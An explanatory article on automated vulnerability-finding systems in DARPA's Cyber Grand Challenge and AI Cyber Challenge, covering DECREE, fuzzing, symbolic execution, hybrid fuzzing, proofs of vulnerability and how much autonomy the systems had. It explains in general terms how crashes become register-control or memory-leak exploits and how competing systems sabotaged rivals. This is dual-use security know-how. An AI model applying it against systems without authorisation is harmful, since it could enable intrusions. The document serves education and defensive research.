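# Autonomous cyber reasoning systems from the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge to the AI Cyber Challenge

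## What is a cyber reasoning system, and when is one an agent?

A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is a program that finds security flaws in other software, proves that they are real and repairs them, with no human help while it runs. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-shot research for the US military, has run two CRS prize contests. In the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), from 2014 to 2016, seven finalist systems attacked and defended compiled programs, which a processor can execute, without having the source code. In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), from 2023 to 2025, systems looked for flaws in real open-source code written in C and Java, and their builders could use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

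DARPA's *Announcement of Competition Under the America COMPETES Act* (2013) describes "unmanned" systems that can "autonomously reason about novel program flaws", prove that the flaws exist and formulate defences. This could describe either a machine that works out for itself what to do with unfamiliar code or a very long script that runs unattended. Both could find and fix the same flaw, so competition scores alone don't show which kind of system won.

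### Flaws and repairs

A bug is a defect in a program's code or specification. For example, a programmer might reserve 64 bytes of memory for a user's name and forget to check that the name fits. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody can use to break a system's security. The missing check becomes a vulnerability if the program accepts names over the internet, because a stranger can then send a long name that overwrites adjacent memory. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, such as a 200-byte name whose last bytes make the program run instructions chosen by the attacker. A patch is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability, in this case a line that rejects any name over 64 bytes.

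*BF Software Security Concepts*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a vulnerability more exactly, as a chain of weaknesses, each causing the next, that starts with a bug and ends in an error an attacker can exploit. Fixing the bug resolves the vulnerability, while fixing a fault further along the chain only mitigates it, according to NIST's *Bug, Fault, Error, Weakness, or Vulnerability* (2023). A patch that rejected only names of exactly 200 bytes would stop the exploit above but leave the program vulnerable to a name of 201 bytes, and a checker that only reran the old exploit would accept this patch. A semantically correct patch removes the cause of the flaw and preserves the program's intended behaviour.

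Heartbleed, a missing length check in the encryption library OpenSSL, was present in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before a fix was released in spring 2014. By then it had exposed about half a million secure servers to theft (DARPA, 2016). Until its discovery, Heartbleed was a zero-day, a real flaw that the software's maintainers did not know of. Contest organisers cannot count on a supply of zero-days, so they mostly write their own flaws, called planted vulnerabilities, into the test programs. Scoring is far easier because the organisers know where these flaws are.

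### The tools

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of mutated inputs and keeping those that reach new code or crash the program. A fuzzer might start with the name "alice" and lengthen it or repeat and scramble its letters, trying thousands of variants a second until one causes a crash. Each run takes little compute, and the method needs almost no understanding of the target.

Fuzzing does badly at exact checks. Symbolic execution handles them better because it treats the input bytes as unknowns and solves for values that make the program follow a chosen path. If a program continues only when seven times a four-byte number equals 4,914, a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing, while a symbolic executor can solve the equation to get 702. But every yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths, so thirty branches in a row can produce about a billion. The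 usual compromise is hybrid fuzzing, in which the fuzzer does most of the exploring and symbolic execution solves the checks that mutation cannot pass.

Neither tool can do much with a large codebase without a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to one part of the code. A harness for a PDF library, for example, might pass a block of bytes directly to the function that reads fonts. A sanitizer is instrumentation that stops a program when it makes a given kind of error and reports the error. A read one byte past the end of a buffer usually goes unnoticed, but with a sanitizer compiled in, the program halts at that instruction and prints where the read happened.

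With these, a machine can produce a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input or small program that demonstrates the flaw when the organisers run it. A PoV can do much less than an exploit and doesn't have to take control of the program. Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025) explains that a PoV in the AIxCC final only had to supply bytes that crashed the program or triggered a sanitizer. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability just as narrowly, as a flaw that enables a crash reachable through a harness. A login page that accepts the wrong password is a serious vulnerability by NIST's definition, but it would have earned no points if nothing crashed.

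The basic tools already existed when the contests began. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) lists fuzz testing and symbolic execution among the "semi-automated technologies" that already helped human analysts. Analysts still had to choose which tool to run on which program, decide when to give up, judge whether two crashes came from the same bug, and determine whether a patch was safe to install. A CRS has to do all of that without human help. The part that assigns computing power and tasks and decides what to submit is called the orchestrator. For every system in both contests, one can ask whether the orchestrator has to be an agent in any interesting sense or can be a few thousand lines of ordinary scheduling code.

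### The two contests

DARPA (2013) announced the CGC on 22 October 2013 as the first tournament for fully automatic network defence systems. Its format came from capture the flag, a game in which security experts look for weaknesses in unfamiliar software and defend their own copies. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) calls the CGC "Capture The Flag for autonomous computers".

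Of the 104 teams that registered in 2014, 28 took part in the qualifying event on 3 June 2015. Their machines had 24 hours to analyse and secure 131 programs. Human players of the same game usually get about ten programs and 48 hours, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*, so no team of people could have kept up. Seven teams reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, where their machines played on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had cut down for the contest.

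Seven years later, DARPA (2023) launched the successor, AIxCC, on 9 August at the Black Hat security conference, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI lending technology and expertise. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 42 entrants in *SoK*, a study of the finalists' code and the organisers' records. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind the winning team, but they checked their account with the organisers and all the finalists. The semifinal in August 2024 reduced the field to seven, and DARPA (2024) gave each finalist $2 million and a year to improve its system.

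The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge final did their work before DARPA named the winners in August 2025, the month people usually give for the final. DARPA had scheduled the scored round to open on 26 June, and Trail of Bits, a New York security company with a competing system, wrote on 2 July that the round had started. DARPA announced the results on 8 August in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

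| Place | CGC final, 2016 | AIxCC final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Mayhem, by ForAllSecure: $2 million | Atlantis, by Team Atlanta: $4 million |
| Second | Xandra, by TECHx: $1 million | Buttercup, by Trail of Bits: $3 million |
| Third | Mechanical Phish, by Shellphish: $750,000 | RoboDuck, by Theori: $1.5 million |

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded the start-up ForAllSecure, and TECHx was a joint team from the company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia. Shellphish, a group of graduate students from Santa Barbara when it qualified in 2015, also reached the AIxCC final. Team Atlanta included members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Theori has staff in the United States and South Korea.

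### Two senses of autonomy

DARPA called all of these machines autonomous, and in one sense they were. The "Full Automation Requirement" in the CGC rules barred people from helping with any part of the reasoning, including reverse engineering and writing patches, during the qualifier and the final. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016) stated that teams' remote access would end at 3 p.m. the day before the contest, after which staff would unplug the cable and certify that the machines had no outside connection. The machines might then face several competitions. Only one would be the real final, and no signal would identify it. If hardware failed, referees could try to reinstall a system from a sealed disc without the team's help, and teams did not have to attend.

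AIxCC kept the principle but ran the systems on rented cloud computers. DARPA revoked the teams' access to their own accounts as each round opened. lkmidas (2025), a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, describes a round as an exchange between two programs, in which the organisers' interface hands out tasks and the CRS receives and processes them. Zhang and colleagues report that the scored round lasted around 143 hours.

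Full automation, then, means that people don't intervene during a set period. They spent years building the systems beforehand, and AIxCC finalists had three unscored exhibition rounds in which to find and fix failures. A ban on human help also doesn't determine how a machine decides what to do. Even a dishwasher running a fixed cycle works without human help. DARPA's CGC rules blur the difference between "autonomous" and "automatic" by defining "Autonomous Patching" as "the automatic patching of security flaws".

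The other sense is goal-directed autonomy, the degree to which a system itself selects subgoals and actions, over time, to reach an objective. This can vary independently of full automation. A programming assistant that asks permission before every command may still choose its own route through a large task. Buttercup and RoboDuck, the second- and third-placed systems of 2025, ran equally unattended and both counted as autonomous under the rules, but they differed a great deal in how much they chose. Zhang and colleagues describe Buttercup as a set of "deterministic workflows", in which engineers had already divided the job into well-defined subtasks and used LLMs only where older tools fell short. Theori built RoboDuck on its own software library, which was meant to let the LLM run as much of the operation as possible.

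The difference matters beyond the contests because security is a test case for the researcher Eric Drexler's wider claim that bounded services can do work people assume needs agents. Finding and repairing flaws is hard, but it is one of the better candidates for such work, so the claim would be stronger if fixed sequences of tools did it as well as a free-ranging agent and weaker if they kept losing.

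### Five questions

"Agent" is a word that people stretch to cover almost anything, so it helps to ask about particular features. Five questions do most of the work:

1. Who sets the objective?
2. Does written code or a model choose the next step?
3. Which actions are possible?
4. How long do plans and memory last?
5. What ends the work?

One useful way to tell whether written code or a model decides the next step is to ask whether someone with only the source code could draw a complete chart of which step may follow which. If so, written code decides, however random the details. Nobody can predict the ten-millionth input a fuzzer will try, for example, but a programmer wrote its loop (mutate, run, keep what is new, repeat), and the fuzzer will never leave that loop to read the documentation. If the chart has a point where the model can choose any next step it judges best, the model decides.

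The range of actions is a separate question because a model that can only choose between "retry" and "give up" has very little freedom. Memory matters because a system that forgets everything after each task cannot pursue a goal across tasks. The last question is whether the system stops when a time limit is reached or a test result triggers it, or decides for itself when the job is done.

The answers are very different for a word processor's spell-checker and a general coding agent, which is an LLM that uses a computer to carry out a whole task for a programmer.

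| | Spell-checker | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective? | Its programmers, once: mark words missing from the dictionary | The user, in a sentence or two; the model works out the subgoals |
| What chooses the next step? | Written code: take the next word, look it up | The model, after reading the result of the last step |
| Which actions are possible? | Underline a word, suggest another | Read and edit files, run programs, often install software and use the internet |
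| How long do plans and memory last? | One word at a time, apart from a list of words the user has added | Hours or longer, often with notes that outlast the session |
| What ends the work? | The end of the text | The model's judgement that it has finished, unless a person or a spending limit steps in |

A person sets the top-level objective even for systems at the agent end of the table, but leaves more of it open. Unlike "mark words missing from the dictionary," the objective "make the login page faster" needs interpreting, and the system forms its subgoals by interpreting it.

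Here, a bounded pipeline is a system whose programmers fixed its steps, tools and stopping points in advance. An open-ended agent is one in which a model chooses its own next steps towards a goal, with few limits on their order or number. The spell-checker is a bounded pipeline, and the coding agent is open-ended. A CRS can combine the two. For example, a model may decide freely how to write a patch, inside a program that allows it five attempts and then moves on to the next flaw. It is better to say which parts of such a system are agents than to classify the whole.

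The AIxCC final shows why one has to take the questions separately. DARPA answered several of them for every team. It set the objective by sending each CRS a body of code in which to find and fix flaws. It also limited the possible actions. During a round, the machines could use the internet to reach only the contest's own interface, the LLM services that DARPA had approved, and whatever they needed to build and run the harnesses. DARPA decided what ended the work, too, by giving each task a deadline and not counting anything a team submitted after overspending its budget. No finalist was as free as a coding agent on a programmer's laptop, however much its builders trusted the model. The teams decided whether code or a model would pick the next step and how much the system would carry over from one step to another, and their systems differed greatly on both points.

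## How was the computer simplified for the 2016 contest?

In the CGC, DARPA limited the machines much more severely, partly by simplifying the software they had to analyse. The target programs could run only on DECREE, a small operating system layered on top of Linux. DARPA (2014) released DECREE two years before the final and called it "incompatible with any other software in the world".

The incompatibility was deliberate, because DARPA was paying programmers to write vulnerable software and then publishing it. According to *CGC Executable Format*, a page of contest documentation hosted by Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS), one goal of the file format was that these programs would not run "outside of captivity". The format also imitates the standard Linux format so that teams could easily adapt their existing tools.

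DARPA also wanted the targets to be unfamiliar. Its *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) explains that the programs would follow no known network protocol, so that all knowledge of them had to come from automatic analysis. A database of common web server failures would have been of little use.

### Seven system calls

A program must make a system call to the operating system to reach a disk or a network. Linux offers several hundred system calls, while DECREE has seven, most of which behave like their standard Unix counterparts, as LegitBS documents.

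| Call | What it does | What an analysis tool has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| terminate | Ends the program | This path stops here |
| transmit | Sends bytes out | Nothing changes inside the program |
| receive | Reads bytes in | These bytes are the unknowns |
| fdwait | Waits until a connection is ready | The program continues, perhaps after a timeout |
| allocate | Obtains more memory | Some new addresses are usable |
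| deallocate | Gives memory back | Those addresses are no longer usable |
| random | Supplies random bytes | These bytes are also unknown, unless the tool fixes them |

Symbolic execution benefits most from the short list of system calls. A symbolic executor can work through a program's own instructions, but each system call usually needs a model, which is code that describes what the call returns and which memory it changes. If the model is wrong, the executor follows paths that cannot happen or misses ones that can. A small team can write and test seven models. Writing several hundred would be a large project, and many of them would depend on things outside the program. For example, the result of opening a file on Linux depends on the file's name, its permissions and the contents of the disk. If the name contains unknown bytes, the executor has to consider every file it might refer to.

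### What the other restrictions removed

DECREE had no file system or any other way to store data between runs. DARPA started a fresh copy of the program for each connection and destroyed it when the connection closed. A flaw therefore had to be triggered within a single connection, which ruled out attacks such as posting a forum message that harms the next person to read it. A tool could also replay any input from an identical starting point. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes one benefit for the team's machine, Mechanical Phish. After the team made the random call return constants, every run of a program was the same until it first received input, so the fuzzer could skip start-up and begin each run at that point.

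Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) adds that DECREE had no threads, signals or shared memory. Threads are parts of a program that run at the same time, and a bug may appear only when their steps happen in a particular order. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Signals are interruptions that can arrive between almost any two instructions. Without threads or signals, a tool had far fewer possible orders of events to consider. Some remained because a target could consist of several programs that exchanged messages over channels DARPA had connected in advance.

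DARPA chose 32-bit Intel x86 processors to make the contest accessible, and this also made programs easier to analyze. Tools had to decode only one instruction set, and addresses were half as long as on a 64-bit machine, which keeps a solver's equations smaller.

The rules on writing code made the targets more regular. In 2013 DARPA said that target writers could use any compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions. Team Shellphish describe a stricter rule, under which all code came from the compiler clang or from a library that DARPA supplied. LegitBS's instructions for target writers, *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, restricted hand-written assembly code to a program's first few instructions and its system calls. Compilers produce code in recognisable patterns, whereas a person writing assembly can make a program jump into the middle of an instruction, so that the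 same bytes have two meanings. A tool that decodes those bytes incorrectly will also decode everything after them incorrectly.

Each target also contained all its library code, so there were no outside libraries to find. But authors could write their own versions of standard functions, so a tool could not rely on recognising the one that copies text, for example. The instructions required programs too complex for anyone to test every possible input. According to Trail of Bits, the programs included games, content management systems and image processors.

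DECREE let a program execute instructions from its stack, the region of memory that holds temporary data. This simplification helped attackers more than analysts, because an attacker who overflowed a buffer on the stack could supply new instructions and run them. Most modern operating systems forbid stack execution by default to prevent such attacks.

### Two accepted proofs

In an ordinary game of capture the flag, players prove they have broken into a computer by reading a secret file. DECREE had no files, no user accounts to take over and no other software to launch, so an attacker with complete control of a program could still only make the same seven calls. DARPA therefore had to invent another goal for attackers, one that a referee program could check.

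The final accepted two kinds of PoV. A Type 1 PoV showed control of the processor's registers, the small slots that hold the values in use. The attacking program first agreed on two values with the organisers' system. It then had to crash the target with one value in the instruction pointer, the register that holds the address of the next instruction, and the other in a second register. Team Shellphish report that an attacker had to control at least 20 bits of each. If the values are random, an accidental crash has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching both.

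A Type 2 proof showed a leak of secret data. DARPA placed a page of 4,096 random bytes at a fixed address in every target and changed the bytes for each connection. The attacker had to report any four consecutive bytes from the page.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues, who helped organise the contest, explain in *House Rules* (2018) that Type 1 represented running an attacker's code on a remote computer and Type 2 represented stealing secrets. Both required more than the 2015 qualifier, where a crash from memory corruption was enough, and more than the AIxCC final.

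Yan's *Challenge Information* describes a target from the final that had a flaw of each kind. It is a text adventure in which a character called Bob must escape from a DECREE program through one of seven portals, which correspond to the system calls. The game accepts messages that are too long for the space reserved for them, which allows a Type 1 proof. One repair is to reduce the maximum length from 256 bytes to 128. Bob can also look at coloured lights that display the contents of memory, green for 1 and white for 0, so four bytes of the secret page take 32 lights. TECHx's Xandra and the system built by the finalist team CodeJitsu successfully attacked all six opponents in the first round in which attacks on this program could run. Both had therefore produced a working proof within a few minutes of receiving the program.

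Because the secret page was always at the same address, a machine could block any message that seemed to contain that address instead of fixing the flaw. Price and colleagues found that the few network filters used in the final did little else. This defence would protect very little outside the contest, because real secrets aren't stored at an address that everyone knows in advance.

### The team interface

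Capture-the-flag players often attack one another's computers directly, but in the CGC, machines submitted every exploit and patch through a program called the Team Interface, and DARPA launched the exploits and installed the patches. A machine could upload a PoV of up to 10 megabytes, a patched replacement of up to 50 megabytes for one of its own programs, or a set of rules for filtering network traffic. LegitBS (2016) gives an example from the human contest that reused this format the same summer, in which a team submits a patched program with a single typed command.

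DARPA ran each PoV against the chosen opponent up to ten times in a round. Each attempt could last up to 15 seconds and use up to 64 megabytes of memory, but could not save anything for the next attempt. A new PoV ran in the round after a team submitted it. A patch took effect two rounds after submission, and the program was offline for the round in between, which lowered the team's score.

The interface gave each machine a list of the active programs (never more than 30 at once), the results of its attacks, and measurements of how its patches performed. It also reported crashes and supplied copies of every opponent's patches and filters. A separate connection let the machine watch network traffic without changing it. DARPA withheld some information that would have helped with planning. It did not tell machines when a program would be withdrawn or which opponent was which, and it gave them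 no way to find out a patch's score before installing it.

This was a very narrow range of actions. A human intruder often logs in to a computer, looks around and decides what to try next, but a CGC machine had to put its whole plan for an attack into a PoV before submitting it. The PoV could respond to what the target sent back, but the machine could not intervene during those 15 seconds. Its remaining choices were which programs to work on, which PoV to send to whom, and when to patch. A programmer could list all of these before the contest, so a machine could play the complete game without inventing a new kind of action.

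The programmers could still be inventive within the limits. Price and colleagues describe one team whose PoVs took control of a rival's program and then entered an infinite loop to slow down the rival's services. The interface accepted these like any other PoV.

### Did DECREE make the contest possible?

Many members of Team Shellphish thought that DECREE was "the biggest thing that made the CGC possible" with the technology of the time. *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, by GrammaTech, one half of the second-placed team, also says that DECREE's small number of system calls made analysis easier.

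The final provided some evidence for this view. DARPA's challenge programs had to be free of assembly tricks, but the competing machines could add code to their patched programs that crashed or overloaded a rival's tools. Every machine could download these patched programs and look for remaining flaws. Team Shellphish had one of the best analysis systems in the world, but did not dare to run its heavier analysis on them because a rival might have made them hard to analyse, even though they were still small and still ran on DECREE. The team knew of no other team that did. Commercial software and malware often contain similar obstacles to analysis.

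Despite its simplicity, DECREE could run programs with serious flaws. The organisers recreated several famous ones for it, including Heartbleed and the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that spread across the internet in 2003. Neither flaw needs anything that DECREE lacks. Heartbleed leaks nearby memory, which suits a Type 2 proof, and Slammer used an overlong message to overflow a buffer on the stack, which suits a Type 1 proof. But a recreation leaves out most of the original program, and a missing check is much easier to find in a small network service than in a library the size of OpenSSL.

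Trail of Bits objected that teams had spent years fitting their tools to DECREE's peculiarities when "the real world doesn't run on DECREE". So the company converted more than 100 of the contest's target programs to run on Linux, Windows and macOS, mainly by replacing DECREE's seven system calls with each system's own equivalents. According to the documentation for the converted collection, *cb multios*, the originals were incompatible with most existing analysis tools. The conversion let other researchers test their own tools on the same flaws, but it did not show how well the contest's tools would work on ordinary software.

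The best evidence that these techniques work on ordinary software comes from Mayhem, the winning system. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* reports that, before DECREE existed, researchers at Carnegie Mellon used an earlier version on programs from Debian, a widely used edition of Linux, and reported 1,200 crashes after running it for 15 minutes at a time. After the contest, an engineer at the company ran Mayhem on objdump, a tool that displays the contents of compiled programs. Other people had recently fuzzed its core library, and reports of new bugs had tailed off. In about 60 hours on one workstation, Mayhem found 12 more flaws, three of which corrupted memory and might have let an attacker run code. ForAllSecure sells Mayhem and had reason to publicise a success, but the flaws have public identification numbers and the library's maintainer fixed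 them.

Only part of the CGC task carried over to real software, however. The engineer chose the target, sorted the crashes each morning, reported them and restarted the search after adding the maintainer's fixes. ForAllSecure describes no automatic exploits or patches for objdump. The program was also a fairly convenient target, since it mostly reads a file and prints a description of it, much as a DECREE program reads from a connection and replies. Shellphish's judgement therefore looks too strong for bug-finding, which already worked on some real software, but much more plausible for the full sequence of finding, proving and patching flaws without human involvement. AIxCC abandoned DECREE, a change that Zhang and colleagues list among the main differences between the contests, but the AIxCC organisers still supplied the harnesses.

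## How did the 2016 systems find and prove bugs?

Even on DECREE, a machine had to search for the inputs that made a program fail. According to Team Shellphish, all seven finalists did this with American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free fuzzer written by Michal Zalewski. The finalists differed in what they added to it.

AFL keeps an input if it causes a transition between two blocks of instructions that no earlier input caused. If every extra repetition of a loop counted as new, AFL would keep too many inputs, so it groups repetition counts into ranges that double in size (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and keeps an input only if it reaches a new range. This feedback lets AFL build valid inputs for a program without knowing its input format.

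### Where each technique gets stuck

Suppose a program reads four bytes of a message as a number and compares it with 19,114,957. If they match, the program copies the rest of the message into a 64-byte space without checking the length. The constant comes from a similar example in *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016). Any long message that passes the comparison will trigger the bug, but a random guess has one chance in 2³² of matching. At a thousand runs a second, trying every value would take about 50 days, but the qualifying event lasted one day.

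AFL's feedback doesn't help here. A guess with three correct bytes follows the same path as a guess with none, so AFL doesn't keep it. If the program compared the bytes one at a time, each correct byte would cause a new transition, and AFL could find the bytes separately, with a 1 in 256 chance of guessing each.

Symbolic execution passes this check easily. Call the four bytes b₀, b₁, b₂ and b₃. Intel processors store the least significant byte first, so the program takes the dangerous branch only if

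b₀ + 256·b₁ + 65,536·b₂ + 16,777,216·b₃ = 19,114,957

where each byte is a whole number from 0 to 255. A constraint solver, which is a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, returns the only answer (205, 171, 35, 1) almost immediately.

The trouble with symbolic execution is path explosion. For example, a program might read 100 characters, count the Bs, and fail if there are exactly 75. Each character is either a B or not, so the program has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 1.3 million trillion trillion. *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) reports that none of four leading symbolic executors, including an early version of Mayhem, found this bug within an hour.

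Their own technique, veritesting, found it in 47 seconds. It describes both sides of a simple branch in one formula instead of following each side separately. On 1,023 ordinary Linux programs, veritesting raised the number of bugs found from 76 to 148. But it has to return to following single paths when it reaches a system call or other code that is hard to describe in advance, and the bigger formulas take longer to solve. Stephens and colleagues think that merging paths this way only delays the explosion in the number of paths.

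A fuzzer handles the counting program better. AFL tracks roughly how many Bs an input contains but not their positions, so it doesn't have to work through the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements.

### Driller, step by step

Driller, the bug-finding engine of Mechanical Phish, was a hybrid fuzzer built around AFL. It worked in a loop:

1. AFL fuzzes the program and keeps the inputs that reach new transitions or new loop ranges.
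2. If AFL finds nothing new after a set number of mutations, which depends on the input's length, Driller counts it as stuck.
3. Shellphish's symbolic executor, angr, follows each of the kept inputs through the program along the path that the input took before.
4. At each branch, Driller checks whether the other side would be a transition that AFL has never reached. If so, the solver looks for an input that goes that way.
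5. Driller gives any new inputs to AFL, and the loop repeats until the program crashes or time runs out.

In the four-byte example, AFL might start with a message that begins "AAAA" and soon get stuck. The symbolic executor follows that message to the comparison and finds that no input has passed it. The solver supplies the four correct bytes, and AFL then lengthens the rest of the message until the copy overflows its 64-byte space.

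Step 3 could still cause a path explosion if the input bytes were unknown. Driller avoids this by pre-constraining them, which means adding a condition that each byte equals the one in AFL's input. The executor then has only one path to follow. When it reaches a branch worth taking, it removes these added conditions, keeps the ones the path imposes, and calls the solver.

Stephens and colleagues illustrate this with a program that requires exactly 25 Bs among 100 characters and then a particular four-byte number. AFL can find an input with 25 Bs but cannot find the number. The executor follows that one input through the counting, and the solver returns a new input with both 25 Bs and the right number.

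One program from the qualifying event needed several turns of the loop. It took a design for an electrical circuit as input and checked how the parts were connected. AFL reached only 58 blocks of code before it got stuck at a check for one of two numbers, 13,980 or 809,110, which selected what the program would do. Symbolic execution got past this check on its first turn and another on its second, and AFL then explored 271 more blocks without help. On its third turn, symbolic execution produced inputs that added specific components to the circuit, such as circuit breakers, and AFL mutated these inputs until the program crashed. This took about two and a quarter hours. Neither AFL nor symbolic execution crashed the program on its own.

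### How much did the combination help?

Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 of the 131 qualifying programs, leaving out five made up of several communicating parts. Each program had up to 24 hours and four processor cores for fuzzing, and all the programs shared another 64 cores for symbolic execution.

| Method | Programs crashed, out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
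| Fuzzing alone | 68 |
| Driller | 77 |

Fuzzing found most of the crashes. The fuzzer AFL failed to crash 58 programs and got stuck on 41 of them. The solver used for symbolic execution produced useful new inputs for only 13 of those 41, and these inputs led to crashes in nine more programs. Symbolic execution alone had also crashed three of those nine, so only six required combining it with fuzzing.

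Some of the other 28 stuck programs may have hit limits that Stephens and colleagues acknowledge. Driller relies on AFL's record of transitions, and many programs compare text with one shared routine. After an input has passed through that routine for one command, the same transitions no longer look new when the program checks for a different command, so Driller may not try to solve the second check. In programs that verify a checksum of the message, almost any mutation makes the checksum wrong, so AFL becomes useless on that part of the input and the solver has to do all the exploring, which brings back path explosion.

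Driller's 77 crashes matched the total of the top-scoring team in the qualifying event. Stephens and colleagues say the comparison isn't quite fair because they had more time to refine their tool. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) report in *Mechanical Phish* that Shellphish's actual entry, which the team built in two and a half weeks, crashed 42 programs.

In a mailing-list discussion, Eißfeldt's *'Driller' tool uses AFL* (2016), Zalewski said he thought Driller's approach was viable and the DARPA programs were probably a legitimate benchmark, but that finding new bugs in real, heavily fuzzed software would be stronger evidence. Mayhem later found such bugs in objdump, which supports hybrid fuzzing, though not Driller itself.

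Shellphish's programmers had decided in advance when Driller would call the solver, which conditions it would supply and where it would send the results.

### From a crash to a proof

To prove a bug in the final, a system had to control two registers or leak data from the secret page; a crash was not enough. Mechanical Phish started from an input that AFL had found and used three components to work out how far that input controlled the program's registers and memory. It did not try to identify the programmer's mistake.

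PovFuzzer ran the program repeatedly, changing one input byte at a time to find which bytes affected the registers at the moment of the crash. This was fast and gave the team a fallback when they hit bugs in angr. It did not work if the program had first done much arithmetic on the bytes, such as multiplying them.

Rex was slower but could handle such arithmetic, because it followed the crashing input symbolically and had a formula for each register and memory value. It then tried a fixed list of exploitation methods and used the solver to check whether any could produce a valid PoV. When a crash was useless but a later failure might not be, Rex could look for a changed input that avoided the crash and let the program continue.

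Colorguard looked for leaks, which often don't cause a crash. It kept the input fixed, treated the secret page as the only unknown, and tracked how its bytes affected the output. This let it detect secret bytes that the program had combined with other values, which a search of the output would miss. The solver then determined whether an attacker could recover four consecutive secret bytes. This was too slow to run on every input, so Colorguard examined only those that AFL had kept and could miss a leak on a path that AFL didn't distinguish from earlier ones.

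Random numbers complicated all of this. A target might print a multiplication problem with random factors and continue only after receiving the answer. Random numbers were held constant during fuzzing, so AFL received the same problem every time, but in the contest the factors changed with each connection. Team Shellphish therefore put a small constraint solver inside every PoV. During the attack, the PoV could read the new problem and calculate the answer using equations that Mechanical Phish had worked out beforehand.

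In the final, Shellphish's Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15 of the 82 targets, still the most of any finalist. Mayhem came next with 11, ten of them in the first 49 of the 95 rounds, before a fault disabled it for much of the contest. Some of Mechanical Phish's shortfall came from ordinary programming errors, such as a leftover check that made PovFuzzer reject every target that consisted of several programs. The team blamed the rest on scheduling problems it never identified.

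Shoshitaishvili and colleagues concluded, however, that automatic exploitation needed more than their "bag of techniques". Human attackers often use other features of a program to arrange its memory before triggering the bug. Mechanical Phish could not go back and do this, so it depended on AFL happening to produce a crash with the memory already suitably arranged. Arranging the memory is a subgoal, so here the system's lack of goal-directed autonomy probably did prevent some exploits.

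### Mayhem's mixture of techniques

Mayhem began as a research project on symbolic execution and exploits. The original version, described by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, reported a bug only if it could also produce a working exploit that opened a command line. ForAllSecure spent thousands of hours over two years preparing for the CGC, much of it improving the symbolic executor.

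The contest persuaded the Mayhem team that looking for one best technique was a mistake, as David Brumley, the company's chief executive and a professor at Carnegie Mellon, explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018). Mayhem's final version combined fuzzing and symbolic execution with crash exploration, which searches around a known crash because one bug often has others nearby. A feedback loop let each technique build on what the others had found.

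By the end of the contest, fuzzing had found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%. But these figures count only the technique that finally uncovered each bug. Mayhem's symbolic executor often reached a promising piece of code and passed it to the fuzzer, which then found the flaw. The bug in the four-byte example would be counted under fuzzing, even though fuzzing could not have reached it alone.

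Trail of Bits noticed the same pattern. *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) explains that the team's system recorded the history of every crash. Most crashes came from captured network traffic that had passed through a fuzzer, then a symbolic executor, then a fuzzer again.

Driller's measurements give some idea of how misleading the split could be. In the 13 programs where the solver helped, symbolic execution directly found 15.1% of the transitions that Stephens and colleagues recorded, and fuzzing from the solver's inputs found another 56.5%. Nearly three-quarters of the exploration therefore depended on symbolic execution, but a count like Mayhem's would include only the 15.1%. The effect was much weaker across all 41 programs where fuzzing got stuck, at 3.3% and 12.5%. Mayhem's 33% is therefore almost certainly too low as a measure of symbolic execution's contribution,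 but the right figure depends on how many of the targets had exact checks that the solver could pass.

### Bugs at 28 cents each

Carnegie Mellon had earlier applied this kind of search to ordinary software in Debian, which had too many programs for anyone to have time to examine each one. According to Brumley, Mayhem analysed 37,391 programs using three years of processor time, spread over many machines. It found 13,875 new bugs, which caused 2.6 million crashes, and produced 250 exploits that would open a command line. Brumley puts the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit, compared with the $145,000 a human expert earned for three exploits at a 2016 contest.

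A 2014 paper by Avgerinos and colleagues gives smaller totals of 33,248 programs, 11,687 bugs and 152 confirmed exploits. Both of Brumley's prices seem to come from this paper. At 28 cents each, 11,687 bugs cost about $3,270, or $21.50 for each of the 152 exploits, whereas Brumley's totals would give less than $16 per exploit. The 28 cents was an estimate of what the work would have cost on Amazon's rented computers, but the experiments ran on a private cluster.

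Most of these bugs had no security implications, as one of Mayhem's creators confirmed in a message to a security mailing list, *1.2k bug reports for Debian, some may be security* (Rebert, 2013). Mayhem had varied the programs' files, settings and typed commands, but not their network traffic. People who crash a program on their own computer by typing a strange command usually gain nothing they didn't already have. The bug becomes dangerous if, for instance, the program runs with more privileges than its user.

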